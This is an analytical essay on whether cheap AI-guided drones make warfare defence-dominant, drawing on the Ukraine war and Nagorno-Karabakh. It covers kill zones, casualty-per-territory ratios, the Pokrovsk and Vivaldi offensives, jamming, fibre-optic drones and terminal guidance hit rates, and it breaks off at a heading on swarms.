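# Will Cheap AI-Guided Drones Make Conventional Warfare Defence-Dominant?

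## What defence dominance means and how drones hold a front

Warfare is defence-dominant when taking territory requires far more people and resources than holding it. The idea belongs to offence-defence theory, a branch of international relations about how weapons, terrain and tactics make conquest easier or harder. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, military analysts have argued over whether cheap drones are making warfare defence-dominant.

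President Volodymyr Zelensky says Ukraine will make 10 million drones in 2026, and Russia is on course for more than 7 million, according to NPR's *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (2026). People still fly most of them, but onboard software increasingly helps with tasks such as steering over the last stretch to a target. The front line, more than 700 miles long, has moved only incrementally since late 2022.

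The dispute is about whether drones have made the losses involved in taking territory too high. Evidence about long-range strikes, or about who is winning, does not settle that question. An army that cannot take a village may still be able to burn refineries a thousand kilometres away, and a country can lose a war through exhaustion or politics while its front barely moves.

### Measuring the balance

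*What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Suppose a defender has spent $100 million on a sector and an attacker would need $300 million of forces to capture it, so the balance is 3. If the defender then buys $10 million of drones and the attacker needs another $90 million to overcome them, the balance rises to 390/110, or about 3.5. The attacker has to spend nine dollars to offset each extra dollar of defence. That marginal ratio matters more to a government planning next year's budget, while a general deciding whether to attack tomorrow would use the overall balance of 3.5.

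T.X. Hammes, a research fellow at the US National Defense University, uses a looser definition in *The Tactical Defense Becomes Dominant Again* (2021). He considers the defence dominant when attacking in battle requires much greater resources than defending. Neither definition sets a threshold, so two analysts can agree on every number and still disagree about whether the defence is dominant.

Dominance in this sense does not make a defender safe, because an attacker with four times the defender's budget can afford to spend three times as much. The advantage also goes to whoever holds the ground, even if they took it by invading. German troops in France had this advantage during the First World War, and Britain and France suffered heavy losses trying to push them out. Russia seized land quickly with armoured columns in early 2022, and Ukraine now has to attack positions defended by Russian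 drones to get it back.

The number of drones can shift the balance too. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) built simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks. In both, growth in investment favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high. In a ground war, for example, a few hundred drones might leave most of a front unwatched, which helps the attacker, who chooses where to strike, while several million can cover all of it. This is a toy model, but it fits the history reasonably well. In early 2023, analysts were overrating FPV drones (small first-person-view drones that a pilot steers through the drone's camera, usually to crash it into a target). Three years later, those drones help to form a belt that large ground forces can hardly cross.

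### Inside the kill zone

Soldiers call that belt the kill zone. It covers both sides of the front line, and drones there find and strike most things that move. The Foreign Policy Research Institute, which ran a programme called *The Kill Zone* in June 2026, gives the zone's depth as 15 to 20 km or more, up from a couple of kilometres earlier in the war. NPR gave a width of 10 to 20 miles (16 to 32 km) in October 2026. The two figures may not be comparable, because people who quote them often don't make clear whether they mean one side of the line or both.

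A strike starts with detection. Crews keep reconnaissance drones over the front almost continuously, using thermal cameras to pick out body heat at night. Ukraine's infantry on the line also report what they see from their holes; Lee told NPR that they act more as spotters than as a barrier. Their reports go into Delta, a Ukrainian software platform that puts drone video, acoustic sensors, satellite data and soldiers' messages on one shared map. Andriy Zagorodnyuk, Ukraine's defence minister from 2019 to 2020, writes in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that data now moves fast enough to cut the time from sighting to strike to minutes, sometimes seconds. His claim helps explain why simple FPV drones do so much damage, since somebody has usually found the target before the drone takes off.

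Then an operator gets the job. Lee told the podcast ChinaTalk in 2025 that a typical FPV crew has four people: an engineer who arms the munition, a pilot, a co-pilot who navigates, and someone who flies a small camera drone and directs the pilot to the target. The pilot crashes the FPV drone into the vehicle or soldier. Against one or two soldiers, another crew may drop a grenade from above instead.

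Mines and artillery also contribute much to the defence. Russian infantry avoid open fields and keep to tree lines, so Ukrainian gunners destroy the tree lines, and drones lay mines that push the survivors onto predictable paths. Lee describes how North Korean troops in Russia's Kursk region at first attacked in platoons. For the first few days, so many Russian reconnaissance drones were overhead that the Ukrainians could not use their artillery effectively. Once they could, they inflicted heavy casualties, and the North Koreans switched to squads. Artillery makes large groups too vulnerable, so attackers come in small ones, which drones then hunt.

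Vehicles stop short of the front because they are the easiest things to spot. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general who visited Ukraine in October 2025, reported in CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* that vehicle movement within 15 km of the front was difficult to impossible. Each armoured vehicle or gun that goes in can face dozens of attacks a day. Infantry therefore walk the last 10 to 15 km. A spokesman for Ukraine's 59th brigade told NPR about a group that would need four hours to cover one kilometre, because the men hide every time they hear a drone. At that pace, 10 km would take 40 hours.

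Those were Ukrainian soldiers, on the defending side. Moving through the kill zone is dangerous for both sides, and defenders have to move to bring up food and ammunition, evacuate the wounded and relieve tired troops. Ukraine uses machines for much of this work. Lee estimated in 2025 that about 90 percent of missions by Ukrainian ground robots were logistics, with loads of up to 300 pounds. Heavy bomber drones also fly in supplies. A speaker on ChinaTalk's *WarTalk* said in 2026 that drones created the problem of the kill zone and also enable troops to fight within it.

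So drones hinder defenders as well as attackers, and defence dominance requires that they hinder attackers much more. They probably do, but the defence then depends heavily on its drone crews. Lee reports that in many places Ukraine has fewer than 10 soldiers per mile of front, in positions of two to four people. If the drone crews behind them die or lose their links, very little is left to stop an advance. The Russian army has recognised this, and CSIS describes Ukrainian drone control centres as the army's main tactical target.

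### How much of the killing drones do

Lee asked more than 15 Ukrainian battalion and brigade commanders, or their intelligence officers, what share of current casualties came from drones. The most common answer was 80 percent, and answers ranged from 75 to 95. Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* also gave about 80 percent in May 2026. Zagorodnyuk writes that drone units make up 20 percent of Ukraine's force and cause over 80 percent of enemy casualties. According to the Irregular Warfare Center, a US Defense Department body, Ukraine's command claimed 35,351 Russian casualties for March 2026, 96 percent of them reportedly from drones.

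The agreement among these numbers is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of them come from Ukrainian officers and Lee is a source for much of the English-language reporting. Ryan warns that analysts often get their data from drone units, which are always competing for resources. Lee doubts that the figure would carry over to another war. It is high partly because Russia now sends men forward in ones and twos, too few to justify an artillery barrage. In a large conventional war, he would expect artillery to be the main killer, at least at first.

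Radio-controlled FPV drones are also cheap, costing as little as $350 each according to the Kyiv Independent (May 2026). An army can build more than 130 FPV drones for the price of one Javelin, the American anti-tank missile, according to *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025), an article for the US Army War College. Even if only one drone in ten hits its target, that is 13 hits for the same money.

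But the drones fail often, especially against good armour. In May 2025 Ukraine's 20th Mechanized Brigade used more than 60 FPV drones against two "turtle tanks", which carry improvised outer shells to protect them from drones. The first tank stopped only because its gearbox exploded. Sixty drones at $350 each cost $21,000, still far less than two tanks. But that figure excludes the trained crews, who are scarcer than the drones.

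### April 2026, worked through

Russia's advance in April 2026 shows how many casualties an attacker can suffer for little ground. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, reported 35,203 Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded that month. DeepState, a Ukrainian group that maps the front, counted 141 additional square kilometres under Russian occupation. Together, these figures imply about 250 casualties per square kilometre.

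Both inputs are Ukrainian, and one comes from a wartime ministry. The casualty count covers the whole front, so it includes Russians who were defending, resting or carrying supplies. The ratio is also sensitive to how much ground Russia gains. If Russia had gained half as much for the same losses, the figure would have doubled without any drone becoming deadlier, and in a month when Russia loses ground the ratio is meaningless. The area is uncertain too. Lee told ChinaTalk that maps had become less accurate because infiltrating soldiers walk up to 10 km past the front line, and because Russian units drop flags from drones to make their own commanders think they have advanced.

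The largest omission is Ukraine's own losses, and two invented figures show how much they matter. If Ukraine had lost 7,000 killed and seriously wounded that month, the ratio of losses would be five to one in its favour. If it had lost 20,000, the ratio would be under two to one, which a country with Russia's population might accept for a long time. In Glaser and Kaufmann's terms, 250 per square kilometre is part of the numerator. It is strong evidence that attackers suffered very heavy losses in April 2026, but it doesn't show how many men and drones, or how much money, it took to hold the front.

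### The case for defence dominance

Hammes had predicted something like this before the invasion. He reads military history as a series of shifts in advantage between attacker and defender. Castles favoured the defender until states could build and pay for siege artillery. Rifled weapons, mass production and field fortifications favoured the defender again from the late American Civil War until near the end of the First World War. Tanks, aircraft and new German tactics then restored movement, and the attacker has mostly had the advantage in conventional war since.

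Hammes argues for a new swing towards defence because attackers have to move, and movement produces a signature that cheap sensors can pick up. Defenders can stay in prepared positions, watch through passive sensors, talk over buried cable and emit nothing until they fire. As weapons gain range, defenders can also spread out and still concentrate their fire, while attackers may have to pass through chokepoints. Hammes thought it reasonable to expect hundreds or even thousands of loitering munitions against each brigade-sized attack.

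Hammes allowed for an exception in Nagorno-Karabakh, where Azerbaijan used modern drones in 2020 to beat Armenia, which was defending with twentieth-century weapons and ideas. His account therefore gives the advantage to defenders who have adapted, a much narrower claim than the title of his article. His later texts are more guarded. The title of his 2024 chapter, *The Rising Dominance of the Tactical Defense?*, ends in a question mark, and in the abstract of *Rising Dominance of the Tactical Defense* (2025) he says the truth lies somewhere between continued offence dominance and a period of defence dominance.

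The new ingredient is what the political scientist Michael Horowitz calls precise mass: accurate weapons cheap enough to use in very large numbers. Armies used to choose between a few accurate weapons and many inaccurate ones. Davis explains what the end of that choice does to an assault with the help of Frederick Lanchester's equations from the First World War. When both sides use aimed fire, each side loses men in proportion to the number of enemies shooting at it:

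$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -bD, \qquad \frac{dD}{dt} = -aA$$

Here $A$ and $D$ are the numbers of attackers and defenders, and $a$ and $b$ are how effectively each side shoots. Fighting strength therefore grows with the square of numbers. Three hundred attackers have a nine-to-one advantage over 100 equally effective defenders, which is why armies mass before an assault. If drones kill or stop half of the attackers on the way in, the 150 who arrive have an advantage of only 2.25 to one, because halving their numbers cuts their strength by three quarters. If drones kill or stop two thirds of them, the two sides are equally strong.

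Davis does not conclude that the defence wins, because troops need mass both to take an objective and to hold it, and massing gets them killed in either case. He quotes Jack Watling, a British land-warfare researcher, who said of the Nagorno-Karabakh war, "I don't think it's a defense-offense issue." This is a serious objection to Hammes, and the supply problem inside the kill zone supports it. Still, the defender needs less mass than the attacker, so Hammes's asymmetry holds in a weaker form than he first gave it. Ukraine has held long stretches of the front with a handful of hidden men per mile, backed by drones, while an attacker who wants the ground must eventually put people on it and keep them alive there.

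In a November 2023 essay, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, described a positional war reminiscent of 1914–18 and hoped that technology, including drones, would break the deadlock. Millions of drones followed, but for the next two years the front still moved slowly and with heavy losses. By 2025, according to Shashank Joshi of *The Economist* on ChinaTalk, Zaluzhnyi was writing that the scale and accuracy of modern drones negate fortifications, armour plating and body armour. His original hope could still be realised. Small Wars Journal credits a Ukrainian counterattack in February 2026 to local drone superiority, a temporary state in which one side's drones fly freely and the other's mostly cannot.

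### Biddle's rival explanation

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, thinks technology gets too much credit. His theory, set out in the 2004 book *Military Power*, is that results in war depend mostly on how armies use their forces. Deep positions, dispersion, cover, reserves and skilled troops produce stalemate, and attackers break through where the defender lacks them. Writing in Military Times (2023), he applied this to Ukraine and argued that the war's results were mostly familiar, even where its tools were new.

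He backed this with loss rates. In a year and a half, Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half the tanks they started with. Germany lost 113 percent of its opening stock of tanks in 1943 and 122 percent in 1944, and Britain lost 98 percent of its tanks in four days at Amiens in 1918. For artillery, he assumed that Ukrainian guns caused 85 percent of Russian casualties and used Ukraine's own count of those casualties, which gives about eight casualties per hundred rounds, compared with three in the Second World War and two in the First. He saw this rise as a long trend continuing at roughly the same rate, because soldiers respond to deadlier weapons by spreading out and hiding.

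The tank figures are good evidence against the claim that the tank is obsolete, but they are a weaker answer to Hammes. The Soviet Union lost 80 percent of its opening tank stock in 1944, the year its army drove the Germans out of Ukraine and deep into Poland, and the British won at Amiens. An army can take heavy losses and still gain a great deal of ground, but in April 2026 heavy losses gained only 141 square kilometres.

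The artillery figures are out of date because they measure casualties per shell, and drones now cause most casualties. One Ukrainian brigade commander told Lee that artillery caused 90 percent of casualties in the summer of 2023, when Biddle was writing, and that drones now caused 80 percent.

The part of Biddle's 2023 argument about adaptation holds up much better. Thermal blankets, two-man positions and 15 km walks are extreme forms of dispersion, cover and concealment. Skill also still matters. In Lee's 2025 account, the last real breakthrough was Ukraine's surprise attack into Kursk in 2024, which succeeded against poorly trained conscripts whose fortifications were good but did not form a coherent defence. Russia also had little drone capability there, so the case fits Biddle and Hammes about equally. But Biddle's argument leaves out the fact that soldiers who scatter this widely to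 survive can hardly gather for an attack.

Expert opinion has moved in the meantime, though less uniformly than the headlines suggest. In *Evolution Not Revolution*, published by the Center for a New American Security in February 2024, Pettyjohn (2024) judged that people still piloted most drones, that few drones were networked together, and that massed artillery still dominated battlefield outcomes. Attacking had become "difficult but not impossible". By November 2025 Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, was calling drones a tactical revolution but doubted that they would stay dominant as countermeasures improved. Nick Carter, a former head of Britain's armed forces, was more sceptical, arguing in *A New Way of Warfare Requires More Than New Tech* (Carter 2026) that drones substitute for artillery and infantry that Ukraine lacks, and have produced stalemate. In April 2026 Zagorodnyuk,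 a former Ukrainian minister with an obvious stake in the answer, argued that the changes amount to a revolution in military affairs, meaning a shift that makes established doctrine unreliable, and that they favour defence "at least in its present phase". Part of the movement in opinion reflects the war itself, since drones overtook artillery as the main killer after Pettyjohn wrote. Part is about what counts as a revolution, on which Carter and Zagorodnyuk disagree sharply, though they largely agree about how hard it has become to advance.

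## How attackers gain ground against drones

Attackers have captured ground despite enemy drones several times since 2020. The test for defence dominance is how far and how fast they advanced, and how heavy their losses were. Taking a village or a tree line is a tactical gain. Operational manoeuvre is rarer. It happens when large formations get through a gap and keep moving until the defender has to give up a whole sector, as German tanks did in France in 1940.

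### A defender who cannot stop the drones

The quickest success came in Nagorno-Karabakh, a region inside Azerbaijan that Armenian forces had held since the war of 1991–94. Azerbaijan attacked on 27 September 2020. Its drones destroyed about 60 air defence systems in the opening phase, and Armenia lost about a third of its tanks. Armenia shot down 26 drones, but at least 15 were loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target and then crash into it, so Azerbaijan would have lost them anyway. After 44 days Armenia surrendered and ceded much of the territory.

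Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) argue in *International Security* that drones get too much credit. They describe air warfare since the 1960s as a contest between hiding and finding, in which aircraft try to find targets without exposing themselves and air defences try to find the aircraft without revealing their own positions. In their account, drones face the same contest as other aircraft, and the side with better air defence, electronic warfare and skill wins.

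Armenia did badly at almost every step. Many of its radars could not track small, slow targets, and some of its missiles could not reach the altitude at which Azerbaijan's larger drones flew. Its sensors shared little data, so crews sometimes detected a drone that nobody could shoot down. Azerbaijan also converted old An-2 light aircraft to remote control and flew them as bait. Armenian crews revealed their positions when they switched on their radars to track the An-2s, and Azerbaijan destroyed the radars with anti-radiation missiles and loitering munitions. For days afterwards, Armenian troops still moved in large groups, in the open and by daylight.

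The best evidence for this explanation is that some of the same drone models had failed in Libya and Syria, where air defences shot them down. In Nagorno-Karabakh, their advantage shrank once Armenia fielded newer Russian jammers and missiles, though these were too few and arrived too late to prevent Armenia's defeat. Infantry was also decisive. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces marched for five days through forests and ravines to reach Shusha, which some 2,000 Armenians defended with tanks and artillery. The special forces took the city even though fog kept Azerbaijan's drones out of the fight.

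Azerbaijan was also spending more than three times as much on defence as Armenia by 2020, so the war is a poor test of what drones add between equally matched sides. Calcara and colleagues studied the wars with the heaviest drone use and saw little reason to expect a transformation elsewhere. That wider conclusion has held up less well, because they were writing about aircraft of more than 600 kg, which armies bought in dozens. An air defence battery that can shoot down 20 of those can do little about thousands of FPV drones. Their idea of hiding and finding applies much better to Ukraine, although the target there is often the drone's pilot.

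The attacker advanced rapidly in Nagorno-Karabakh, but against a defender that could neither hide nor shoot back. Russia and Ukraine can both hide and shoot back to a considerable extent.

### Isolating the defender at Pokrovsk

Russia's main method in 2025 was to starve Ukrainian positions of supplies before attacking them. The most important case is Pokrovsk, a road and rail hub in the Donetsk region. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) describes how the method worked. The institute is a Washington think tank that maps the front daily and openly favours more support for Ukraine.

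Rubikon, an elite Russian drone unit, developed the technique in the Kursk region in early 2025. Its crews hunted the vehicles that carried food, ammunition and fresh troops to the front. Supplies ran low and rotations became too dangerous, so the defenders on the line grew fewer and more tired. Russian aircraft also dropped glide bombs, which are ordinary heavy bombs with wings and satellite guidance. A pilot can release one from well behind the front, and it can collapse a cellar that would protect soldiers from an FPV drone.

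Russian forces then used infiltration tactics to exploit this weakness and take territory. Groups of one to three infantrymen would slip through the gaps between Ukrainian positions, using cover or underground passages, and head for a rally point in the rear. Once enough had gathered, usually about a squad, they attacked a strongpoint. Many died on the way, but the survivors left Russian and Ukrainian positions so intermixed that neither side held a continuous line.

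The method worked at Pokrovsk, but very slowly. The Institute for the Study of War says the campaign took 22 months, which means it began around the fall of Avdiivka, about 45 km to the east, in February 2024. Russian forces therefore advanced less than 70 metres a day on average. Zelensky said in late October 2025 that Russia had massed some 170,000 troops in the Donetsk region for the push on the city. The institute calls the human and material losses exorbitant but gives no figures, so any estimate of losses per kilometre would be guesswork.

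Pokrovsk's fall did not lead to a larger advance either. By late May 2026 the front there had moved only slightly since the winter. The method itself is probably the limit, because isolation takes months and infantry on foot cannot exploit a gap before the defender digs in further back and sends new drone crews. Along the whole front, Russia gained an average of 13.2 square km a day in 2025, or about 4,800 square km over the year, less than 1 percent of Ukraine.

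By August 2025, Ukraine was fighting back by targeting Rubikon's pilots. Rubikon was also expanding fast, which probably diluted its training. Russia advanced by an average of 2.9 square km a day in the first four months of 2026, down from 9.76 in the same months of 2025. Both figures exclude ground that infiltrators had reached but did not control.

Bad weather can blind the defence for a few hours at no expense to the attackers. On 13 November 2026, fog covered part of the Donetsk region for nine hours from four in the morning. It halved the number of Ukrainian drone sorties, according to *As Fog Settled On The East, Russia Attacked Three Ways* (Axe, 2026), and Russian forces attacked with armoured vehicles and with infiltrators on foot, with mixed results. Ukrainians spotted one armoured column nine miles short of the contested zone, and it "never stood a chance". Half the usual number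 of drones was still enough to catch vehicles that had to drive that far.

### A broken link: the Starlink cut-off

On 1 February 2026 SpaceX blocked Russian forces in Ukraine from using Starlink, its satellite internet service. Russian units had relied on it for command and for flying drones. The Kremlin had already throttled Telegram, a messaging app that many of its own soldiers used. Ukraine counterattacked in the south, and news reports credited it with retaking 78 square miles (about 200 square km) in five days. That is about 40 square km a day, three times Russia's average daily gain along the entire front in 2025.

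The Institute for the Study of War treats the loss of Starlink as a strong catalyst but puts more weight on preparation, because Ukraine had begun the operation by 29 January, before the cut-off, and had planned it for much longer. Ukraine had spent months striking air defences, supplies and drone crews. A Russian military blogger claimed that it then flew 300 to 400 drones at once over a small sector 20 km deep.

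The cut-off also made Russian drone crews easier to spot and kill, because they had to switch to more conspicuous antennas. Losing crews left Russia with fewer drones over the attackers, and in March Ukrainian armoured vehicles got 19 km behind previously observed Russian positions near Oleksandrivka. The institute says using armour so close to Russian drones was "categorically impossible in 2025".

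Positions on this front are scattered and porous, so a vehicle 19 km forward does not mean that Ukraine held everything behind it. Russia probably moved elite airborne and naval infantry units south to deal with the counterattacks, which weakened its planned offensive in Donetsk. But no large Ukrainian force drove through the gap, and the pace of those five days did not last. The method is also hard to repeat, because a foreign company cut Russia's communications on the fourth day of the offensive, and few attackers can expect similar help.

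### Winning drone superiority first

By the spring of 2026 Ukraine was trying to create such conditions deliberately. It aimed to gain drone superiority over one sector for long enough to move troops through it, and this work started far from that sector.

Ukraine first attacked the radars and missile launchers that protected the Russian rear. The Institute for the Study of War found visual evidence of at least 107 such strikes between November 2025 and late May 2026, and confirmed the locations of 89. With fewer air defences to stop them, more drones could make mid-range strikes on the roads and railways behind the front. In May, Ukrainian drones were hitting tanker lorries more than 100 km behind the front, and Russian sources reported attacks on vehicles over 160 km from it. On 21 May, the Russian-installed governor of occupied Kherson restricted civilian lorries on the main highway to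 Crimea.

Closer to the front, Ukraine targeted drone crews. Its drone forces reported hitting 117 Russian launch positions in a single day in May, and interceptor drones were bringing down more of the drones that did take off. Pavlo Palisa, a colonel in Zelensky's office, said in April that Ukraine had 1.3 strike drones for every Russian one, but conceded that Russia still had more where it was concentrating its attacks. A side with such a narrow overall lead can still have a large one in a single sector if it accepts being weaker elsewhere.

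The fullest trial of the approach is Operation Vivaldi, a counteroffensive near Lyman in the north of the Donetsk region. Ukraine's Third Army Corps began it in spring 2026 to gain better defensive positions before winter, and kept it secret for months. Terajima (2026) reports in *Inside Ukraine's secret counteroffensive in heavily fortified Donbas* that the operation had retaken 277 square km and 16 villages by 14 October.

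The attackers struck Russian supply lines and drone crews, then sent small groups of infantry around the Russian positions. These groups cut the defenders off from the rear and blocked their escape. Russia did much the same at Pokrovsk on a larger scale. Ukrainian accounts also describe ground robots in the assaults. A robot with a gun or an explosive charge can approach a strongpoint in place of a soldier. In 2025, nearly all ground robots had carried supplies. Some armoured vehicles reportedly reached Russian fortifications without a single drone attacking them.

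One battalion had a very different experience on its way to the village of Shandryholove. It had to cross a dense minefield and then a river whose bridges were gone. The first group of three men barely made it, and the next two groups set off mines and turned back. Those who got across the river had to wade or use a makeshift log crossing, and reinforcements had trouble following them. Any superiority Ukraine had won did not protect one soldier, who told Terajima that a swarm of FPV drones hunted him after he had crossed and that he said goodbye to his comrades over the radio.

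Shandryholove covers 0.17 square km and took more than a month to capture, while the operation as a whole averaged between one and two square km a day. The difference probably has to do with cover. A village has cellars and walls, and the battalion commander said the Russians had mined this one "abnormally heavily". The fields between villages offer defenders little protection once they have lost their drones and supplies. Since most of the area is open ground, measuring the advance by area makes the attack look more successful than it was.

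Vivaldi mattered for the wider campaign. Cole (2026), in *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war*, calls the operation complete and credits it with thwarting a Russian attempt to envelop the "fortress belt", the chain of defended cities Russia needs to take the rest of Donetsk. Still, 277 square km is equivalent to a square less than 17 km on each side, and the operation took about five months. This is faster than Pokrovsk but far short of operational manoeuvre.

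Vivaldi is good evidence that attackers can still advance against drones, but without a reliable count of Ukrainian losses, it is hard to judge whether attackers can sustain them.

### The front line in the autumn of 2026

Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026* (2026) gives the Institute for the Study of War's figures for October. Russia took or consolidated 139.85 square km and lost 167.14, a net loss of 27.29. It had also lost ground in September. Including places that Russian infiltrators had reached but did not control, October's net loss was 76.38 square km. Ukraine's General Staff put Russian casualties in October at 54,400 killed or seriously wounded, the highest monthly figure of the war up to then.

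Casualties were higher still in November, at 68,104 by the same Ukrainian count. Russia took or consolidated nearly 197 square km that month, but its net gain was just under 20, according to the institute's figures, which Smart and Pfarrer (2026) relay in *Putin’s Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November*. That is about 350 casualties per square kilometre taken, or about 3,400 per square kilometre of net gain. Anyone quoting such a ratio should say which area they used.

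Sources disagree even about which side gained ground. *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (Jomini of the West, 2026) recorded net Russian losses of territory in each of the six weeks up to 30 November, which is hard to reconcile with a Russian gain for the month. Mappers differ over when a position counts as captured and what date to give the capture. The same problem affects April 2026, when DeepState counted a Russian gain and the Institute for the Study of War recorded a net Russian loss of 116 square km. April's ratio of casualties to ground gained is meaningless on the institute's figures, because they show no net gain.

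These disagreements concern tiny areas. The front barely moved in the autumn on any of the maps, while Russia, by Ukraine's count, lost more than 120,000 men in two months. Jomini of the West thinks Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas has very likely culminated, meaning it no longer has the strength to continue. Ukraine took no ground in the last week of November either.

### Would more drones restore manoeuvre?

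US military leaders plan to use large numbers of drones to blast a path for armoured forces. *Achieving Breakthrough* (Dougherty, 2026) argues that this could repeat a mistake of the First World War, when armies answered machine guns and heavy artillery with even more artillery. They tried the creeping barrage, a curtain of shells that moved ahead of the infantry, and short, intense bombardments meant to stun the defenders. In Dougherty's view, this made their situation worse. Shelling could win the first trenches, but it also tore up the ground the attackers had to cross, and defenders could usually bring up reserves before the attackers could bring up their guns.

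Dougherty's alternative is to manoeuvre with small drones. Armies treat these drones as little aircraft that deliver firepower, but he would treat some of them as ground vehicles that travel just above the ground, in what he calls the air littoral. Units of such drones could penetrate, outflank and envelop an enemy as tanks once did, without stopping for mines or rivers. Dougherty and Wiley (2026), in *Maneuver in the Robotic Age*, call such a force a "maneuver swarm". Dougherty expects the change to take a decade or more.

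The First World War is an imperfect analogy for defence dominance, because better artillery also did much to help the Allies break the German front in 1918. At Amiens, British guns silenced most of the German batteries at the start of the attack, and tanks and infantry advanced behind the barrage. Ukraine's gains in 2026 followed a similar pattern, with drones suppressing other drones so that soldiers and a few vehicles could move.

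Rivero (2026), in *The Illusion of the Drone Dome*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Dougherty's. He agrees with Biddle that how an army fights matters more than its equipment. He wants US forces to combine their existing counter-drone systems with deception, jamming, artillery and their own drones, to blind the enemy in one place long enough for a unit to advance. The evidence from Ukraine favours Rivero for now, because armour moved again in 2026 without any new kind of vehicle. But the openings were short, and no army has yet pushed a large force through one.

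Dougherty's swarm might be fast enough to use such an opening, and it would have crossed the river at Shandryholove in seconds. Then, running on batteries, it would have had to clear the houses along the main street and hold them against Russian drones. This took Ukraine's infantry weeks, and it is not obvious that the swarm would have done it any better.

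## Jamming, AI guidance, interceptors and long-range strikes

Most drones at the front still depend on a radio link to their pilot, and both armies work hard to break it through electronic warfare, which means jamming or deceiving the radio and satellite signals that drones and their operators rely on. Fibre-optic cable and onboard AI can both get around this interference. Jammers are one of the few things that protect an attacking column from FPV drones, but defenders rely on them too, so drones that evade jamming do not necessarily strengthen the defence.

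### How jamming works

A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequencies a drone uses, so that its receiver can no longer pick out the pilot's commands. Distance usually helps the jammer. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so the ratio of jamming $J$ to control signal $S$ at the drone is roughly

$$\frac{J}{S} = \frac{P_J}{P_S}\left(\frac{d_S}{d_J}\right)^2$$

where $P$ is the power of each transmitter and $d$ its distance from the drone. If the pilot is 10 km away and an equally powerful jammer is 100 m away, the jamming arrives 10,000 times stronger. Better antennas and changes of frequency help the pilot, but they have a lot to make up for.

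CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar based on dozens of interviews, describes how Russia uses jammers against drones. Portable jammers protect a radius of 200 to 300 m around valuable equipment, while larger ones with their own generators cover much wider areas. Jammers can also block satellite navigation or send false signals that make a drone misjudge its position. Ukraine's own jamming often disrupts Ukrainian drones as well. Pilots can also lose the link when a drone drops behind a hill.

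### Fibre-optic drones

A fibre-optic drone unreels a thin cable as it flies. Commands and video travel through the cable, so there is no radio link to jam. The drone has to carry the spool, though, which leaves less capacity for explosives and shortens the flight.

The cable has also become expensive. In May 2026 the Kyiv Independent reported that the price of a 50 km spool had risen from about $300 to about $2,500, enough to buy seven cheap radio-controlled FPV drones. Both sides import most of their cable from China, but Russia relies on it more. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, says in EMPR's *Ukraine Unveils AI FPV Drone That Hits Without Signal* that the shortage is pushing units towards AI guidance. He sells AI guidance, but the price of cable makes his claim plausible.

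Fibre-optic drones are immune to radio jamming but reportedly still miss as much as 80 percent of the time, according to Army Technology. The figure is rough, but it suggests that many failures have other causes, such as pilot error or the lack of a suitable target.

### Terminal guidance and hit rates

Terminal guidance is onboard software that steers a drone over the last stretch to a target, usually one a person has chosen. The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module, a camera and a small computer board, costs under $100. The pilot finds a target on the video feed and flips a switch, then one algorithm tracks the target while another flies the drone. RBC-Ukraine, citing *Le Monde*, reports that the module guides the final 400 to 500 m, so it can take over before the drone comes within range of a portable jammer. The module also removes the delay in the link, which can be two to three seconds, long enough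 for a lorry driving at 60 km/h to cover 33 to 50 m.

Russia and Ukraine both now use terminal guidance routinely. It was standard across Ukraine's FPV fleet by October 2025, according to DroneXL (2026). *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) reports that all mass-produced versions of Russia's Molniya, a cheap winged drone made of foam and plywood, carry basic AI. The software locks onto a moving, high-contrast shape without recognising what it is. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of one version in September 2025.

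The usual figures for how much autonomous navigation helps come from Bondar's 2025 study. Ukrainian operators told her that cheap FPV missions usually succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, or 30 to 50 percent with highly skilled pilots. The study puts the success rate with autonomous navigation at 70 to 80 percent, so a crew needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These are estimates from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, and they don't separate the effect of the software from differences in pilots, targets and weather.

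The TFL-1 hit its target in all 10 trial launches, but Ukraine's Nemesis brigade reported a hit rate of about 50 percent in its first 20 combat uses, according to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*. With only 20 launches, the true combat rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent. Azhnyuk told UNITED24 Media that the module makes strikes two to four times as effective and adds 10 percent to the cost. A $100 module would add nearly 30 percent to the cost of a $350 drone, so he must be referring to more expensive drones.

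The module is good value even on a $350 drone. If one unguided drone in eight hits, each hit costs $2,800. With the module and a 50 percent hit rate, each hit costs $900. But a skilled pilot who hits 40 percent of the time without any software spends only $875 per hit. The module's main benefit is therefore that it lets ordinary crews do about as well as expert ones, after between half an hour and a day of training. Since trained crews are scarcer than drones, this probably matters more than the savings per hit.

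The software can still fail when fog, rain, snow or darkness degrades its camera images, or when decoys such as inflatable tanks confuse it. However, Euromaidan Press (2026) reports that Ukraine's defence ministry says its long-range drones can tell real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat. Russian crews have also painted vehicles with zebra stripes. Todd Humphreys, quoted in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), says such paint can work because the vehicle no longer resembles the images used to train the software. He expects any one pattern to stop working once developers retrain the software on thousands of striped vehicles.

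### Navigation, target selection and swarms

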